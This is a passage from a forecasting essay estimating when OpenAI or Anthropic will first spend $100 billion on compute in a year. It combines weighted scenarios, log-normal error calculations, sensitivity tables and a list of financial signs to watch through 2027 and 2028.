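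Many forecasts from the same period were accurate or too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, later revised to about 75%, although revenue was slightly ahead and compute growth was mostly on schedule. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. OpenAI's revenue fell short of forecast in October.

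The direction in which people expect forecasts to err has also changed before. Muehlhauser (2016) studied whether forecasters should correct today's views for patterns in past AI predictions, partly because many people believed the field had repeatedly been over-hyped. A forecaster who lowered their AI spending forecasts because of that belief would have underestimated spending in the 2020s by even more.

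Guessing at motives is an even weaker basis for a correction. OpenAI has reasons to exaggerate its plans to investors and Anthropic has reasons to commit cautiously, so a forecaster could lower OpenAI's numbers and raise Anthropic's. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, discussing Cotra's report, had found such adjustments easy to justify but misleading compared with looking at people's track records. That is one person's experience, but it seems right here. OpenAI cut its plans sharply in early 2026 and raised them again within months, so a fixed discount for exaggeration would have improved a forecast in one half of the year and worsened it in the other.

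The record of past forecasts supports a wide range. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked people for 90% confidence intervals on AI questions. On one question, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. The record is also a good reason to give continued fast growth substantial weight, and to treat signed contracts as closer to a floor than to a central estimate.

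### A worked distribution

The arithmetic in the following illustrative calculation is exact, but the weights and central bills are judgements, and another careful reader could choose different ones.

It uses four scenarios for the whole AI market. Each scenario has a weight and central estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending in 2027.

- **Growth stays on trend (25%).** Both companies keep growing about as fast as they have. Depending on the starting point, that gives OpenAI $115 billion to $150 billion and Anthropic $124 billion to $144 billion. The calculation uses $130 billion for each.
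- **Growth slows toward the plans (40%).** OpenAI spends $95 billion, in the upper part of what its plans imply. Anthropic spends $88 billion, more than it has signed for, because it deliberately commits to less than it expects to need.
- **Delays are widespread but demand is strong (25%).** New capacity arrives three to six months late. OpenAI spends $87 billion. Anthropic replaces some of what it's missing with short-term rentals and spends $80 billion.
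- **Demand and funding slump (10%).** OpenAI can't raise much money, and Anthropic drops what it can cancel. They spend $70 billion and $65 billion.

Within a scenario, the actual bill will differ from the central estimate. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that about two times in three the bill lands within roughly 20% of the estimate. The chance that a company with central bill *m* (in billions of dollars) spends more than $100 billion is then

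chance = Φ(ln(*m* ÷ 100) ÷ 0.2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For OpenAI at $95 billion, ln(0.95) ÷ 0.2 is −0.26, and Φ(−0.26) is 40%.

| Scenario | Weight | OpenAI above $100 billion in 2027 | Anthropic above $100 billion in 2027 | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays on trend | 25% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| Growth slows toward the plans | 40% | 40% | 26% | 56% |
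| Widespread delays, strong demand | 25% | 24% | 13% | 34% |
| Slump in demand and funding | 10% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 45% | 37% | 56% |

The last column treats the two companies' remaining errors as independent within a scenario. At $95 billion and $88 billion, for instance, the chance that both fall short is 60% × 74% = 44%, so the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is 56%.

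Calculating within each scenario and then averaging across them gives a 56% probability that at least one company passes. Combining OpenAI's average of 45% and Anthropic's 37% directly, as if they were independent, would give 65%. That is too high because a slump or a shortage of grid connections would hit both companies at once, so Anthropic is most likely to fall short in the same scenarios where OpenAI does.

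Even that correction may be too small, because the companies rent from some of the same suppliers and could share smaller surprises too. If their errors within each scenario were perfectly correlated, the second company would add nothing to the chance, which would be 45%. The true figure is between 45% and 56%, probably nearer 56%, because OpenAI and Anthropic differ a lot in their chips, contracts and finances. A fair estimate for 2027 is about 50% to 55%.

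The calculation for 2028 uses new central estimates of spending and a larger standard deviation, 0.3, because the year is further off. In the slower-growth scenario, the central estimates are $150 billion for OpenAI and $130 billion for Anthropic, which gives a 2% chance that neither has passed $100 billion by the end of 2028. With widespread delays, the estimates fall to $120 billion and $115 billion, and the chance rises to 9%. In a slump, they are $85 billion and $90 billion, and the chance is 45%. If growth stays on trend, the chance is practically zero. Weighting the four scenarios by their probabilities gives a 7% chance that neither company has passed $100 billion by then.

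The illustration therefore gives 56% for 2027, 37% for 2028 and 7% for a later year. Including other developers would change these probabilities very little. Google DeepMind's compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, so that cost would have to grow about 3.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027 to reach $100 billion in 2027.

The ranges are fairly wide, as they should be. OpenAI's compute spending in 2027 has an 80% chance of falling between about $70 billion and $140 billion.

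### How the answer moves

The table keeps every central bill the same and changes only the weights, given in the order trend, slower growth, delays and slump.

| View | Weights | 2027 | 2028 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 25%, 40%, 25%, 10% | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Trusts past growth | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Trusts the plans | 10%, 60%, 20%, 10% | 51% | 42% | 7% |
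| Fears a downturn | 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 38% | 45% | 17% |

Readers who accept Todd's lesson will prefer the second row, and those who give more weight to the fall in AI shares will prefer the last. The two rows differ by 34 percentage points for 2027, but both give a high probability of a first crossing by the end of 2028, at 96% and 83%.

Small changes in the central estimates of the bills affect the chance about as much as the weights do. Raising all the 2027 bills by 10% lifts the chance for that year from 56% to 71%, and lowering them by 10% cuts it to 40%. A modest fall in rents, or a decision to book some costs elsewhere in the accounts, could lower the bills by that much. The chance is sensitive to these changes because so many of the estimates are just below $100 billion.

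If we are less sure of the 2027 bills and use a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the chance rises to 63%, because only one of the two companies has to have a high bill.

### Signs to watch

The most obvious sign that a company is on course to spend $100 billion on compute in a year is a quarterly bill above $25 billion, since four such quarters make $100 billion. A growing company has to reach that level by the third quarter of 2027 to total $100 billion that year. At the slowest steady growth that would still get Anthropic there, its bills would be about $13 billion in the last quarter of 2026, then $16 billion, $21 billion, $27 billion and $35 billion in the four quarters of 2027.

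| Sign | When it should appear | Points to 2027 | Points to 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute bill for the fourth quarter of 2026 | By the end of March 2027 | $13 billion or more | Little change from $9.9 billion |
| Anthropic's bill for the first quarter of 2027 | By mid-May 2027 | $16 billion or more | Below $14 billion |
| Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus | January to March 2027, when the initial periods end | Both sides carry on | Either side gives notice, which could take $20 billion off the year |
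| OpenAI's running capacity | Early 2027, then mid-year | 5.5 gigawatts at New Year, 7 by the middle of the year | 5 gigawatts or less at New Year |
| OpenAI's fundraising | First half of 2027 | The $20 billion round closes, or a share sale goes ahead | Another extension, or a much lower valuation |
| Delivery dates at Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave | Each quarter's results | Delays of a few weeks | Delays of three months or more at several sites |
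| New contracts for 2028 | Throughout 2027 | Little bearing on 2027 | Both companies stop signing, which would raise the chance of a crossing after 2028 |

A forecaster can use these signs to update the weights. Suppose Anthropic reports a fourth-quarter bill of at least $14 billion, about what fourfold growth implies. Assume the chance of such a bill is 60% if growth is on trend, 25% if growth is slowing toward the plans, and 15% in each of the other two scenarios. Multiplying each scenario's weight by the chance of such a bill in that scenario, then rescaling to total 100%, gives new weights of 50%, 33%, 12% and 5%. The probability of a crossing in 2027 rises from 56% to 72%. If the bill is below $14 billion, the same method lowers the probability to 49%. A bill of at least $14 billion would change the forecast more because it is less likely.

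The two companies will disclose very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic's November filing lists it as a non-accelerated filer, which has 90 days after its year ends to publish an annual report, so its audited accounts for 2026 are due by the end of March 2027. By the end of 2027 it should be a large accelerated filer, which has 60 days, so its audited accounts for 2027 would be due on 29 February 2028. The main figures will probably appear a few weeks earlier.

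*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing for its own share sale. If it lists during 2027, its audited accounts for that year should be out by the end of March 2028. If it stays private, outsiders may have only leaks and testimony, and judges applying the resolution rule would wait until 31 December 2028 to settle on a figure. Anthropic's accounts alone could therefore confirm in February 2028 that a company had spent $100 billion in 2027, but they couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI might have spent that much.
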